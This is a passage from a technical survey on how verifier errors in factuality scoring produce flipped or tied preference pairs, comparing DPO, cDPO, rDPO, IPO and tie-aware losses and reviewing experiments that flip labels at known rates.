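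If both responses have a precision of 0.8, neither order is right, so a threshold can only reduce the number of such pairs admitted. A minimum gap of 0.10 still admits 48% of them, compared with 84% of pairs with precisions of 0.8 and 0.5. In a pool of mostly near-equal pairs, with some very unequal ones, a threshold therefore helps mainly by raising the share of very unequal pairs.

An observed gap is also weaker evidence about the true gap than it seems. With a standard deviation of 0.110, the formula of Huang and colleagues gives an 18% chance that a pair with an observed gap of 0.10 is in the wrong order. That would be a fair estimate if large true gaps were as common as small ones. If the true precisions of the responses to a prompt instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten points, the chance is about 29%. Under this assumption, the average true gap for such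 a pair is about six points, compared with the 17 points obtained by dividing the observed gap by J, because most observed gaps of that size are due in large part to chance.

### Errors that both responses share

If the verifier judges a repeated claim the same way each time, wrong verdicts on shared claims don't change the order of two responses with the same number of claims. Suppose the 0.8 and 0.7 responses share 18 of their 20 claims, 14 true and four false. The better response adds two true claims and the worse one adds two false ones, so only the verdicts on these four claims decide the order. The expected gap is still 0.06, but the exact chance of a reversal falls from 21.6% to 2.1%, and the share of flipped pairs after dropping ties falls from 26% to 2.5%. These flip rates are too low if the claims that differ are the hardest to check. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.5 on those four claims,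 16% of the pairs left after dropping ties are flipped.

Work on choosing among candidates from noisy scores has found the same effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. It splits each rewrite's measurement error into a part shared by all rewrites and a part specific to that rewrite. Only the specific part affects which rewrite wins, and it made up about 44% to 60% of the error variance in the paper's runs. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) reports that, for a fixed number of test items, scoring all candidates on the same items overstates the winner's performance much less than scoring each candidate on its own items.

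How much error the responses to one prompt share is unknown for factuality data, but Xin (2026) measured it for mathematics in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*. Xin had a small model answer each of about 25,000 problems eight times and found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's errors on answers to the same problem, though Xin cautions that part of this may reflect that some problems are harder than others. At that correlation, an average over the group's eight verdicts carries only as much information as an average over 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. However, an error shared by two scores does not affect the comparison between them. If the errors in two factuality scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 29% chance of a reversal would fall to 22%.

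### Errors tied to style or topic

Errors that depend on a response's wording or the topics it covers affect only one side of a pair. Suppose the less factual response (precision 0.7) uses vague wording, so that its false claims pass 50% of the time instead of 30%. Its expected score is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, the same as that of the response with precision 0.8. Despite the ten-point difference in precision, the two responses are about equally likely to score higher. If the vague response's false claims pass 60% of the time, it is more likely to score higher than the more factual one, and this likelihood increases with response length.

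*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) considers a paragraph that mixes the lives of two men called Dick Hanley, one of them a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each claim, taken alone, for one man or the other, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100% although it describes no real person. Averaging over more claims doesn't reduce this error, since every claim passes for the same reason.

Comparisons between models show how large such differences can be. Fiedler compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but two language-model judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, largely because they assessed Gemma's answers much less reliably (J of 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's). Factuality checkers have the same problem. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports human-labelled error rates of 79.4% for Flan-UL2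 and 76.2% for GPT-3, while the checker MiniCheck-Roberta estimated 70.0% and 72.5%, reversing their order. Responses sampled from a single model probably differ less in style than responses from different models, but these comparisons show that the assumption of constant error rates can fail badly.

Checking a claim again with the same verifier doesn't necessarily remove such errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) ran a judge nine times on each yes-or-no criterion in a set. The judge was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the criteria. On those criteria, accuracy fell from 10.5% with a single vote to zero with a majority vote of nine.

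Independent and systematic errors also affect training data differently. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency on close pairs averages out over many comparisons, while errors on clearly unequal pairs tend to push an item's score in one direction. Under the independent model, pairs with wide true gaps almost never flip, so if people find many such flips in a dataset, that is evidence of systematic error.

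### Short responses

The variance of a score is proportional to 1/n, so responses with few claims are harder to order. For precisions of 0.8 and 0.7, the normal approximation gives these figures:

| Claims per response | Chance of a reversed order | Equally factual pairs that pass a minimum gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | about 74% |
| 20 | 29% | 48% |
| 40 | 22% | about 25% |

The last column is for two responses with a precision of 0.8. A fixed threshold is thus much looser for short responses. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) discusses the general case, in which noise changes the share selected if the threshold is fixed, and changes the threshold if the selection rate is fixed. To get the same protection at every length, a team would have to raise the minimum gap as the number of claims falls.

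Extra claims help less if the verifier's errors on them are correlated, for example because it retrieved the wrong page for the whole response. If the errors within a response have a correlation of 0.1, 20 verdicts are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about seven, independent verdicts, and the chance of a reversal rises from 29% to 37%. At that correlation, no number of verdicts is equivalent to more than ten independent ones.

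*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound with the same property for judges that add up yes-or-no criteria. The chance of ranking a pair wrongly is at most exp(−Δ²/2V), where Δ is the criteria's combined tendency to favour the better response and V is the variance of their combined error. Δ²/V grows with the number of criteria if they are independent, but levels off if they are correlated. Overlapping claims from a poor splitter also make it level off, because they lengthen the list without adding independent checks.

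### The best and worst of many samples

Some recipes score many responses to a prompt and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest. This widens the true gap, but it also favors pairs in which verifier errors raised the top score and lowered the bottom one.

The second effect appears on its own when all 16 responses have a true precision of 0.8. Each score then has a standard deviation of 0.0755. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the 16 lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest equally far below it, so the best and worst scores differ by about 0.27 although the responses are equally precise. Most such pairs would pass even a minimum gap of 0.20. Without assuming a normal distribution, Viakhirev and colleagues prove that, for M independent unbiased scores, the winner's score overstates its true value on average by at most √((M − 1)/(2M))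 × √V, where V is the sum of the M error variances. Here that bound is 0.21, and the normal model gives an average overstatement of 0.13.

Labels are more accurate when the responses differ in true precision. If their true precisions have a standard deviation of ten points, the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses are about 35 points apart in score and 22 points apart in true precision. Roughly 4% of these pairs are flipped, compared with 29% of randomly chosen pairs. If errors are independent, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses is therefore an effective way to get correct labels, but the score gap exaggerates the difference between the responses.

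The size of the exaggeration depends on how much the candidates actually differ. Hu and Tang measured it by retesting the winning rewrite of an instruction on fresh questions. When the selection had used 16 questions, the winner's advantage over the average candidate was only 1% to 51% as large as it first appeared. The lowest figures came from settings where the candidates barely differed, so the winner was chosen mostly by luck.

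*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee for pairs made from the best- and worst-scored samples. If a scorer's predicted preference probabilities are within δ of the true ones for every possible pair, then as the number of samples grows, the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Because the condition covers every possible pair, a scorer that is accurate on nearly all responses but badly wrong about a few doesn't meet it with a small δ. Drawing more samples also makes those few responses more likely to appear.

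Selection then tends to make that response the chosen one, where it does the most damage. Suppose one of 16 biographies mixes up two people of the same name and scores 100%. It appears in 15 of the 120 possible pairs, but if the recipe keeps only the best and worst responses, it will usually be the chosen response in the prompt's only pair. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry for a scorer that accepts or rejects whole answers. Drawing more samples fully makes up for wrongly rejected answers, because it produces other good ones, but not for wrongly accepted answers.

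Training results fit this picture only partly. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses under a reward model for general quality. Increasing the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 did not steadily improve the trained models and made some worse. Using a response about two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected response worked better than using the lowest-scoring one. Scoring mistakes at the extremes do not fully explain these results, because they should also have made the highest-scoring response a poor choice for the chosen side, where it remained among the best options. Xiao and colleagues instead suspect overfitting, because pairing the extremes gave the lowest training loss but not the best model.

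## Theory: what flipped pairs and ties do to DPO, and losses that allow for them

For a single pair, the DPO loss is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and training pushes the margin z upwards with a strength of σ(−z). A verifier error affects only which response counts as chosen, so it turns z into −z. Most of what follows about flips, and about the losses designed to cope with them, rests on one identity:

ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z

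Both sides equal log(1 + e^z).

### One flipped pair, and many

The weighting by σ(−z) gives a flipped pair the most weight when the model's implicit rewards rank the two responses correctly by a wide margin. Removing the weighting is risky, though, because Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without it can make the model degenerate.

At any margin, the push from a correct label and the push from a flipped one add up to 1, since σ(−z) + σ(z) = 1. Replacing a correct label with a wrong one therefore shifts the total push by the same amount at any point in training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use this property against attackers who flip labels on purpose. They study log-linear models, in which a response's log-probability is, apart from a normalising constant, a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models,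 a flip shifts the pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the model has learned so far. A wrong label on two biographies with nearly the same features can therefore do little damage. Language models are not log-linear when all their layers are trained, so this result is only a guide to how they behave.

On a single label, plain DPO never stops pushing the margin z higher, though the push weakens as z grows. Because z includes the factor β, even a small margin can mean a large change in the model's probabilities. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2.2 means that the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of e²², about 3.6 billion. A model that memorises its training pairs can reach such margins on flipped pairs too.

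Averaging over many pairs gives a milder result. Suppose a share ε of otherwise similar pairs is flipped, and nothing in the text shows which ones. The average push in the true direction is

(1 − ε)σ(−z) − εσ(z) = 1 − ε − σ(z)

This is zero at z = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for a flip rate of 10% and 0.85 for 30%. Random flips shrink the margin, but they don't reverse it unless they outnumber the correct labels. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40% in preference data. If all of that noise were random flips, the margin would settle between 0.4 and 1.4, which is still positive. The harm from random flips thus depends largely on whether the model learns what the pairs have in common or memorises each one.

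### Ties with an arbitrary label

If a coin toss decides which of two equally factual responses is chosen, the average push is ½ − σ(z), which is zero at z = 0. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, reach the same result from a formula for the ideal DPO model π*:

π*(y⁺|x) / π*(y⁻|x) = [ π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

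Here p is the true probability that a judge prefers y⁺. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives an ideal margin of log(p/(1 − p)). For a tie, p is ½, so the ideal margin is 0 and the model should keep the reference model's ratio. On average, ties therefore hold the model close to the reference. But a single tied pair appears in the data with only one label, which has the same initial gradient weight of ½ as any other. If the model memorises that label, nothing else in the data corrects the mistake.

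Chen and colleagues studied clear and tied pairs in practice with a seven-billion-parameter translation model. Each clear pair consisted of the best and worst of 32 translations of a sentence, as ranked by an automatic quality score. Each tied pair consisted of the two different translations with the closest scores, with the slightly higher-scoring one labelled chosen. The margins on the tied pairs hardly moved during one pass through the data, so in that run the model averaged over the tied pairs' labels rather than memorising them.

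A model trained only on clear pairs with β = 0.1 still had near-certain preferences in one direction or the other on held-out tied pairs. Its margins on those pairs had a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13.2. Adding ties with their arbitrary labels to the training data cut the standard deviation to 4.8. It also lowered plain DPO's translation quality somewhat, so the smaller spread doesn't justify including ties without changing the loss.

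### Two corrections with opposite signs

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two losses that take the flip rate as an input. The older one is conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023. It treats every label as wrong with probability ε and averages the losses for the two possible orders:

cDPO = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz

The second form follows from the identity above. The push is now σ(−z) − ε, which falls to zero at z = log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, this happens at about 2.2, and above that the loss pulls the margin back. This limits how much the model can learn from any one label, but it doesn't repair a flipped pair, whose target is still 2.2 in the wrong direction.

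Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO (rDPO) instead. It subtracts the loss for the opposite order and rescales:

rDPO = [ (1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z) ] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε)

Its advantage is that random flips cancel on average. If z is the margin in the true direction, the label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the expected loss is

{ (1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − εℓ(z)] } / (1 − 2ε)
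= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(z) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z)

The ℓ(−z) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so the average loss over noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

A drawback of rDPO is that its loss on a single pair has no lower bound, because as z grows, ℓ(z) approaches zero while −εz/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling. The size of its gradient in z never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% and 2 at 40%. On a flipped pair, the whole gradient favors the worse response. Random flips give the plain DPO loss on a pair a variance of ε(1 − ε)z², and rDPO multiplies that variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at 10% and 25 at 40%.

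cDPO thus weakens every push by ε, and rDPO strengthens every push by ε/(1 − 2ε). Their different aims explain this. cDPO guards against trusting a single label too much, while rDPO undoes the shrinkage that flips cause in an average. To see where each loss settles on noisy data, let q be the probability that a label agrees with the true order, and let a be the flip rate entered into the loss. If the model cannot tell flipped pairs from correct ones, the margin settles where

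- plain DPO: σ(z) − ½ = q − ½
- cDPO: σ(z) − ½ = (1 − 2a)(q − ½)
- rDPO: σ(z) − ½ = (q − ½)/(1 − 2a)

With q = 0.9 and a = 0.1, the margin settles at 2.2 under plain DPO and 1.5 under cDPO, while under rDPO it keeps widening, as it would under DPO with clean labels. All three losses rank the same response higher.

Readers comparing papers should check the sign in the rDPO formula. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prints cDPO's formula under the name rDPO, so it is unclear which loss its rDPO baseline used. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) first states rDPO correctly, but when it extends rDPO to scores for parts of a response, it prints the same loss in both terms, so the correction cancels and leaves the ordinary loss.

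A third option is the exact likelihood of a noisy label:

−log[ (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z) ]

Chowdhury and colleagues start from this loss and obtain cDPO as an upper bound on it. They reject both because neither averages to the clean loss. But a biased loss can still have its minimum in the right place. On average, this one has its minimum at the same margin as rDPO whenever rDPO has one, and it is bounded above and below. Unlike the other two losses, it also pushes less when the model strongly contradicts the label. At ε = 0.1, the push is 0.40 at a margin of 0, 0.26 at −3 and 0.02 at −6. The drawback is that correct labels also lose their force if the model starts out on the wrong side, so the result depends on a reasonable starting point.

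*ROPO* achieves part of this effect by adding a multiple of σ(−z) to the DPO loss. The gradient of the added term is proportional to σ(z)σ(−z), so it approaches zero when z is very positive or very negative. But the DPO term still pushes the model toward the wrong label on flipped pairs that it ranks correctly.

### Fixed targets, soft labels and explicit ties

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a square, which Chowdhury and colleagues write as (z − ½)². Each pair has a fixed target of z = ½, which at β = 0.1 corresponds to changing the probability ratio by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. With random flips at rate ε, the average loss is lowest at z = ½(1 − 2ε), and for an arbitrary tie it is lowest at zero. IPO limits how far the model can go on a memorised flip, but resisted flips can still do harm because the loss's push of 1 − 2z keeps growing as z becomes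 more negative. Applying the rDPO correction to the square loss gives z² − z/(1 − 2ε) + ¼. This still averages to the clean loss, and it has a finite minimum at z = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), or 0.625 at a flip rate of 10%. The missing lower bound in rDPO therefore comes from combining the correction with the logistic loss, not from the correction alone.

Soft labels replace "chosen" and "rejected" with an estimated probability p̂ that the first response is better. cDPO accepts such labels directly if ε is set to 1 − p̂ for each pair, and it then pushes until σ(z) equals p̂. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes shrinking the margin inside the loss instead:

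ℓ( (2p̂ − 1)z )

The push is (2p̂ − 1)σ(−(2p̂ − 1)z). For a tie, p̂ is ½ and the pair has no effect, whereas cDPO pulls its margin back to zero. The paper argues against cDPO with a toy problem of 100 possible actions, where the training data peaked among low-reward actions. cDPO reproduced the data, so its most probable action fell in that region, while DPO and the geometric version put their probability on high-reward actions. The geometric loss still has no stopping point, so although a flipped pair with p̂ = 0.6 starts with a fifth of the usual push, the model can eventually memorise it.

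A positive target margin t, by contrast, makes training push harder for longer, because the loss becomes ℓ(z − t) and the push becomes σ(t − z). ODPO and SimPO use such offsets, as do Chaduvula and colleagues, who add a margin when factuality labels differ. If the label is wrong, a target of 1 raises the initial push in the wrong direction from 0.50 to 0.73. γ-PO, from Sun and colleagues, sets t for each pair from the margin the model currently assigns, with higher targets for wider margins. A flipped pair that the model has already learned would therefore get a higher target.

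Sun and colleagues also relate their targets to label smoothing by finding the ε at which the two losses have equal values. But losses with equal values can still train a model differently. When the formula gives a positive ε for a positive margin, the target has gone up, which strengthens the push, whereas smoothing weakens it.

Chen and colleagues give ties a probability of their own. In one version, based on a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a judge declares a tie when the difference is below a threshold α. The probabilities are

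- y⁺ wins: σ(z − α)
- tie: (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(z − α) · σ(−z − α)

For a pair labelled as a win, this is a target margin of α. For a pair labelled as a tie, the push on the margin is σ(α − z) − σ(α + z), which drives it towards zero. Setting e^α = 3 makes two equally good responses tie half the time. The other version, after Davidson (1970), gives a win a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z) + 2νe^(−z/2)) and a tie 2νe^(−z/2) times that probability. Setting ν = 1 again makes equally good responses tie half the time. This version pushes less strongly on ties, with a push of size 0.32 at a margin of 3, compared with 0.85 for the Rao–Kupper version. On held-out ties, the Rao–Kupper version reduced the standard deviation of the margins to 1.3.

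For factuality data, a tie-aware loss could also use pairs that fail a minimum score gap, by labelling them as ties instead of discarding them. Some of the verifier's ties will be wrong, and on those pairs the loss would train the model to ignore a real difference, though this is a milder error than learning the wrong order.

The next table compares the pushes on a single pair for ε = 0.1, p̂ = 0.9 and t = 1. A negative number means the loss reduces the margin. IPO's numbers are on a different scale, so only their signs and growth are comparable.

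| Loss | Push at z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 3 | Push ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | never |
| cDPO | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 2.2 |
| rDPO | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.17 | never |
| Exact noisy likelihood | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.04 | never |
| IPO | 7 | 1 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric soft label | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.07 | never |
| Target margin | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 | never |
| Rao–Kupper, pair labelled as a tie | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | 0 |

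### What the guarantee for rDPO covers

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for log-linear models, the error in the parameters learned with rDPO is at most of the order of

[ 1 / (sβ(1 − 2ε)) ] · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of pairs and s is the smallest slope of σ over the margins that the model can reach. Under a further condition on coverage, the shortfall in average reward has a bound of the same order. To reach a given bound, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

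The proof assumes the following:

- Clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- Each label flips with the same probability ε, below one half, and the learner knows ε.
- The parameters and the model's outputs are bounded, which also prevents the loss from falling forever.
- For the result about reward, the model is log-linear and the responses sampled from the reference model cover every direction in the space of features.

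For neural networks in general, the bound has a second term that does not vanish as the number of pairs grows. Even for log-linear models, the bound describes how the error scales but not its size. For example, if margins can reach 5, the factor 1/s alone is about 150.

The bound also treats the n pairs as independent, but in the Tian recipe one wrong score can flip several pairs at once. Such pairs contain less information than the bound assumes. The proof that rDPO is unbiased still holds, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on whether the errors are independent.

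### One flip rate, tested against verifier errors

A single flip rate fits verifiers poorly. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) object in *When Human Preferences Flip* that annotation errors depend on what is being annotated. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates noise that is more frequent when two items are close, and describes this as more realistic than uniform noise. Verifiers also tend to flip close pairs more often, and the 14% flip rate calculated earlier was an average over pairs with narrow and wide true gaps.

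Someone who knew only that average would set ε to 0.14. The formulas for where each loss settles then give these margins:

| Loss | Precisions 0.8 and 0.7 (26% flipped) | Precisions 0.8 and 0.5 (4% flipped) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.05 | 3.18 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.14 | 0.72 | 1.59 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.14 | 1.61 | no limit |

rDPO corrects too little where flips are common and too much where they are rare. For the very unequal pairs, the labels are more consistent than the assumed flip rate allows, and the average loss has no minimum.

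Plain DPO does surprisingly well here. Its two margins have a ratio of 3.0, almost the same as the ratio of the true gaps of 30 and 10 points. So as long as verifier errors are independent, DPO without a correction learns a margin roughly proportional to the difference in factual precision. A perfectly corrected loss would instead recover the exact order of every pair. That would be an odd goal for factuality training, because the loss would increase the margin without limit for a pair with precisions of 80% and 81%, just as for one with 90% and 40%.

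Systematic errors, such as those tied to vague wording, can push q below ½ for a whole group of pairs. Every formula above then ranks those pairs in the wrong order. On the probability scale, cDPO shrinks the damage by a factor of 1 − 2a, and rDPO increases it by the inverse factor. No value of ε below ½ can restore the right order.

### When ε is wrong

Suppose the true flip rate is a uniform 20%. Plain DPO, which in effect assumes a rate of zero, settles at a margin of 1.39. With an assumed rate of 10%, cDPO settles at 1.05 and rDPO at 1.95. With the correct rate of 20%, cDPO settles at 0.75, while rDPO's margin grows without limit, as plain DPO's would if every label were correct. With an assumed rate of 30%, cDPO settles at 0.49, while rDPO's margin again grows without limit and its average loss falls without bound.

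A wrong estimate of the flip rate therefore makes cDPO learn somewhat less but never makes it unstable. With rDPO, an underestimate is fairly harmless and only leaves part of the noise uncorrected. If the estimate is too high, only early stopping or other limits on the model keep the margin from growing indefinitely. If flip rates differ between pairs, even the correct average is too high for the pairs least likely to be flipped.

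Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. When a verifier labels the pairs, the held-out labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, so choosing ε well would require at least a small set of pairs whose claims people have checked.

### A separate flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues use the exact noisy likelihood with a separate ε for each pair. They estimate each ε by logistic regression on the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model, and the average and difference of the model's implicit rewards. They do not use the verifier's score gap. A pair has no effect if its estimated ε is ½, and above ½ it trains the model to prefer the response labeled worse, so the method can correct systematic errors that its features can predict. The guarantee holds only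 if the model of the flip probability is accurate. The method also has to learn that model from the same noisy labels, after a warm-up phase in which the language model learns general patterns.

The score gap could be used to set ε, since flips become less likely as the gap widens. How well this works depends on knowing how much the responses to a prompt really differ. Under the two assumptions made earlier about that difference, an observed gap of 0.10 gives flip probabilities of 18% and 29%, at which cDPO would stop at 1.5 and 0.9. A gap of 0.20 gives about 3% and 13%, with stopping points of 3.3 and 1.9. A team could estimate how the flip probability depends on the gap from a few hundred hand-checked pairs, provided that it groups them by number of claims, because short responses have noisier scores.

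Putting these values into rDPO gives the least reliable labels the strongest push. At z = 0, a pair with ε = 0.03 starts with a push of 0.53 and a pair with ε = 0.29 with 1.19. Leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε solves this. If all pairs share one flip rate, the division doesn't change which model is best. If the rates differ, leaving it out gives each pair an average loss of (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z), so doubtful pairs count for less. cDPO and the geometric loss reduce the weight of doubtful pairs without this change.

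Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, let the training data determine each pair's reliability. They give every pair a weight w and model the probability of the observed label as

½ + (w − ½) · tanh(z/2)

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary DPO, w = ½ treats the pair as a tie, and w = 0 reverses its label. A penalty keeps w at 1 unless the model strongly contradicts the label, which lowers w. Luo and colleagues prove that this method recovers the right direction and the detectable flips even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof covers a linear model whose starting fit points the right way.

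They also prove a limit on any such method. Suppose the true margin of a pair is known, and its label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible test for a flip, using that one label, still errs with probability

1 / (1 + e^|z|)

That is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Finding every flip requires margins of about log n, or 9.5 for a dataset the size of the one in the Tian recipe. Flips between nearly equal responses therefore can't be reliably identified from single labels, whichever loss is used. These flips also reduce factual precision the least.

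A verifier's score gap contains more information than a single label, but it is computed from the same verdicts. A biography that merges two people of the same name and scores 100% will usually outscore its rivals by a wide gap. A rule based on the gap would then assign its pairs a flip rate close to zero, and they would affect training at nearly full strength.

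## Experiments that flip labels at known rates

In theory, randomly flipping labels weakens what DPO learns from many pairs but doesn't reverse it as long as most labels are right. The experiments below test this by starting from labels treated as correct, flipping a known share and comparing the trained models. They use everyday plans, Python programs, mathematics problems and human preference data. None flipped factuality labels, so they apply to factuality training only by analogy.

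### DPO with up to 30% of its labels flipped

An appendix to *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* tests DPO itself on flipped labels. The researchers used about 60,000 pairs of plans to train PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, to write step-by-step plans for goals such as seeing a movie. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged each pair and gave a probability p̂ that the plan it preferred was better. The researchers then flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random and trained with plain DPO, with cDPO (label smoothing) and with their own geometric loss.

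PaLM 2-L scored the results by comparing each trained model's plans for 861 test goals with its own. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. Before any preference training, the model won 47.7%.

| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| cDPO | 76.0 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| Geometric loss | 85.5 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 81.1 |

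Plain DPO gained about 35 points when no labels were flipped and 32 when 30% were flipped. Each figure comes from a single training run, and with 861 test goals the sampling error alone is about 1.3 points. The result with 10% of labels flipped is therefore indistinguishable from no harm.

cDPO did worse than no correction at every flip rate, but flips explain little of the gap. It trailed DPO by 7.2 points before anyone had flipped a label, and by 8.9 points at 30%. The cause probably lies in how the experiment set the smoothing. For each pair, cDPO's ε was 1 − p̂, the judge's own doubt about that pair, and had nothing to do with the flip rate. Many pairs in this dataset have a moderate p̂, so cDPO stopped early on them. When the researchers removed the pairs with p̂ of 0.8 or more, cDPO fell 16 points behind DPO without any flips.

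On other data, smoothing did little harm or even helped. cDPO scored 2.9 points lower than DPO on conversations labelled for helpfulness and 0.4 points lower on conversations labelled for harmlessness. When the researchers trained one model on both sets, whose labels partly conflict, cDPO scored one to two points higher than DPO. Sun and colleagues also compared DPO with a loss they call rDPO, though its printed formula is cDPO's, on data without deliberate flips. Their loss had slightly higher benchmark averages than DPO (42.0 against 40.7 with a Llama 3 model, 20.3 against 19.9 with a Mistral model). The plan experiment therefore shows that smoothing by a judge's confidence can hurt performance more than a 30% flip rate does. It doesn't test cDPO with ε set to the true flip rate, as its inventor intended for noisy labels.

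The geometric loss won most often at every flip rate, but it wasn't more resistant to flips. It lost 4.4 points between no flips and 30% flips, while plain DPO lost 3.6, so its lead shrank. The geometric loss used a β of 0.3 and DPO used 0.1, the values that had worked best for each on clean labels.

The appendix also contains indirect evidence on whether the models memorised the flipped labels. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers didn't flip any labels but replaced every p̂ with its average over random flips, which moves it towards one half without changing which plan is preferred. cDPO's loss is linear in p̂, so its average over the dataset is about the same in both versions. A model that learns averages should therefore score about the same in both, while a model that memorises individual labels should do worse with real flips. cDPO scored 73.3%, 72.1% and 71.9% with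 softened labels, against 73.4%, 71.7% and 70.6% with flipped ones. These differences are within the sampling error, which suggests that this model mostly averaged over the flips.

The same judge produced the labels and scored the trained models. In a separate check, people agreed with it on 81.3% of plan comparisons, so by human standards nearly one in five labels behind the "no flips" column may be wrong. The win rates cannot measure how much those errors hurt the trained models, because the judge would make the same mistakes when scoring. A factuality experiment would have the same problem if it flipped a verifier's labels and then measured the result with that verifier.

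### Reinforcement learning with corrupted test results

Programming tasks make cleaner experiments because running a program against tests gives nearly error-free labels. Researchers can corrupt the test results during training and still evaluate the trained model with the correct ones. The studies below mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to one prompt. Training then makes each answer more or less probable depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. With GRPO, as with preference pairs, the model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

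Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, sampling 16 programs per problem. Their measure, essentially the share of tests passed on 90 other problems, was 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 after training on correct test results. In the main experiment, they inverted every test result for a whole group with probability p, turning passes into fails and fails into passes.

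| Groups inverted | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.880 | 0.817 | 0.599 |

Each score averages three to six runs. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in score with 30% of labels flipped is 0.4 to 3.7 points, so the harm is real but small.

The arithmetic behind this tolerance resembles that of flipped pairs. Inverting a whole group reverses its update, so inverting groups with probability p makes the average update 1 − 2p times the clean one. At p = 0.3, the average update keeps its direction but has 40% of its clean strength. At p = 0.5 it should be zero, yet the model still improved on its starting score. The model could still learn from one part of the reward that Plesner and colleagues had left uncorrupted, a penalty for answers without a proper code block.

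Inverting whole groups turns out to be a mild kind of noise. With the error rate fixed at 10%, Plesner and colleagues varied which results flipped together:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results of a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results, for all programs in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results of one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
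| Nothing: each result flips separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

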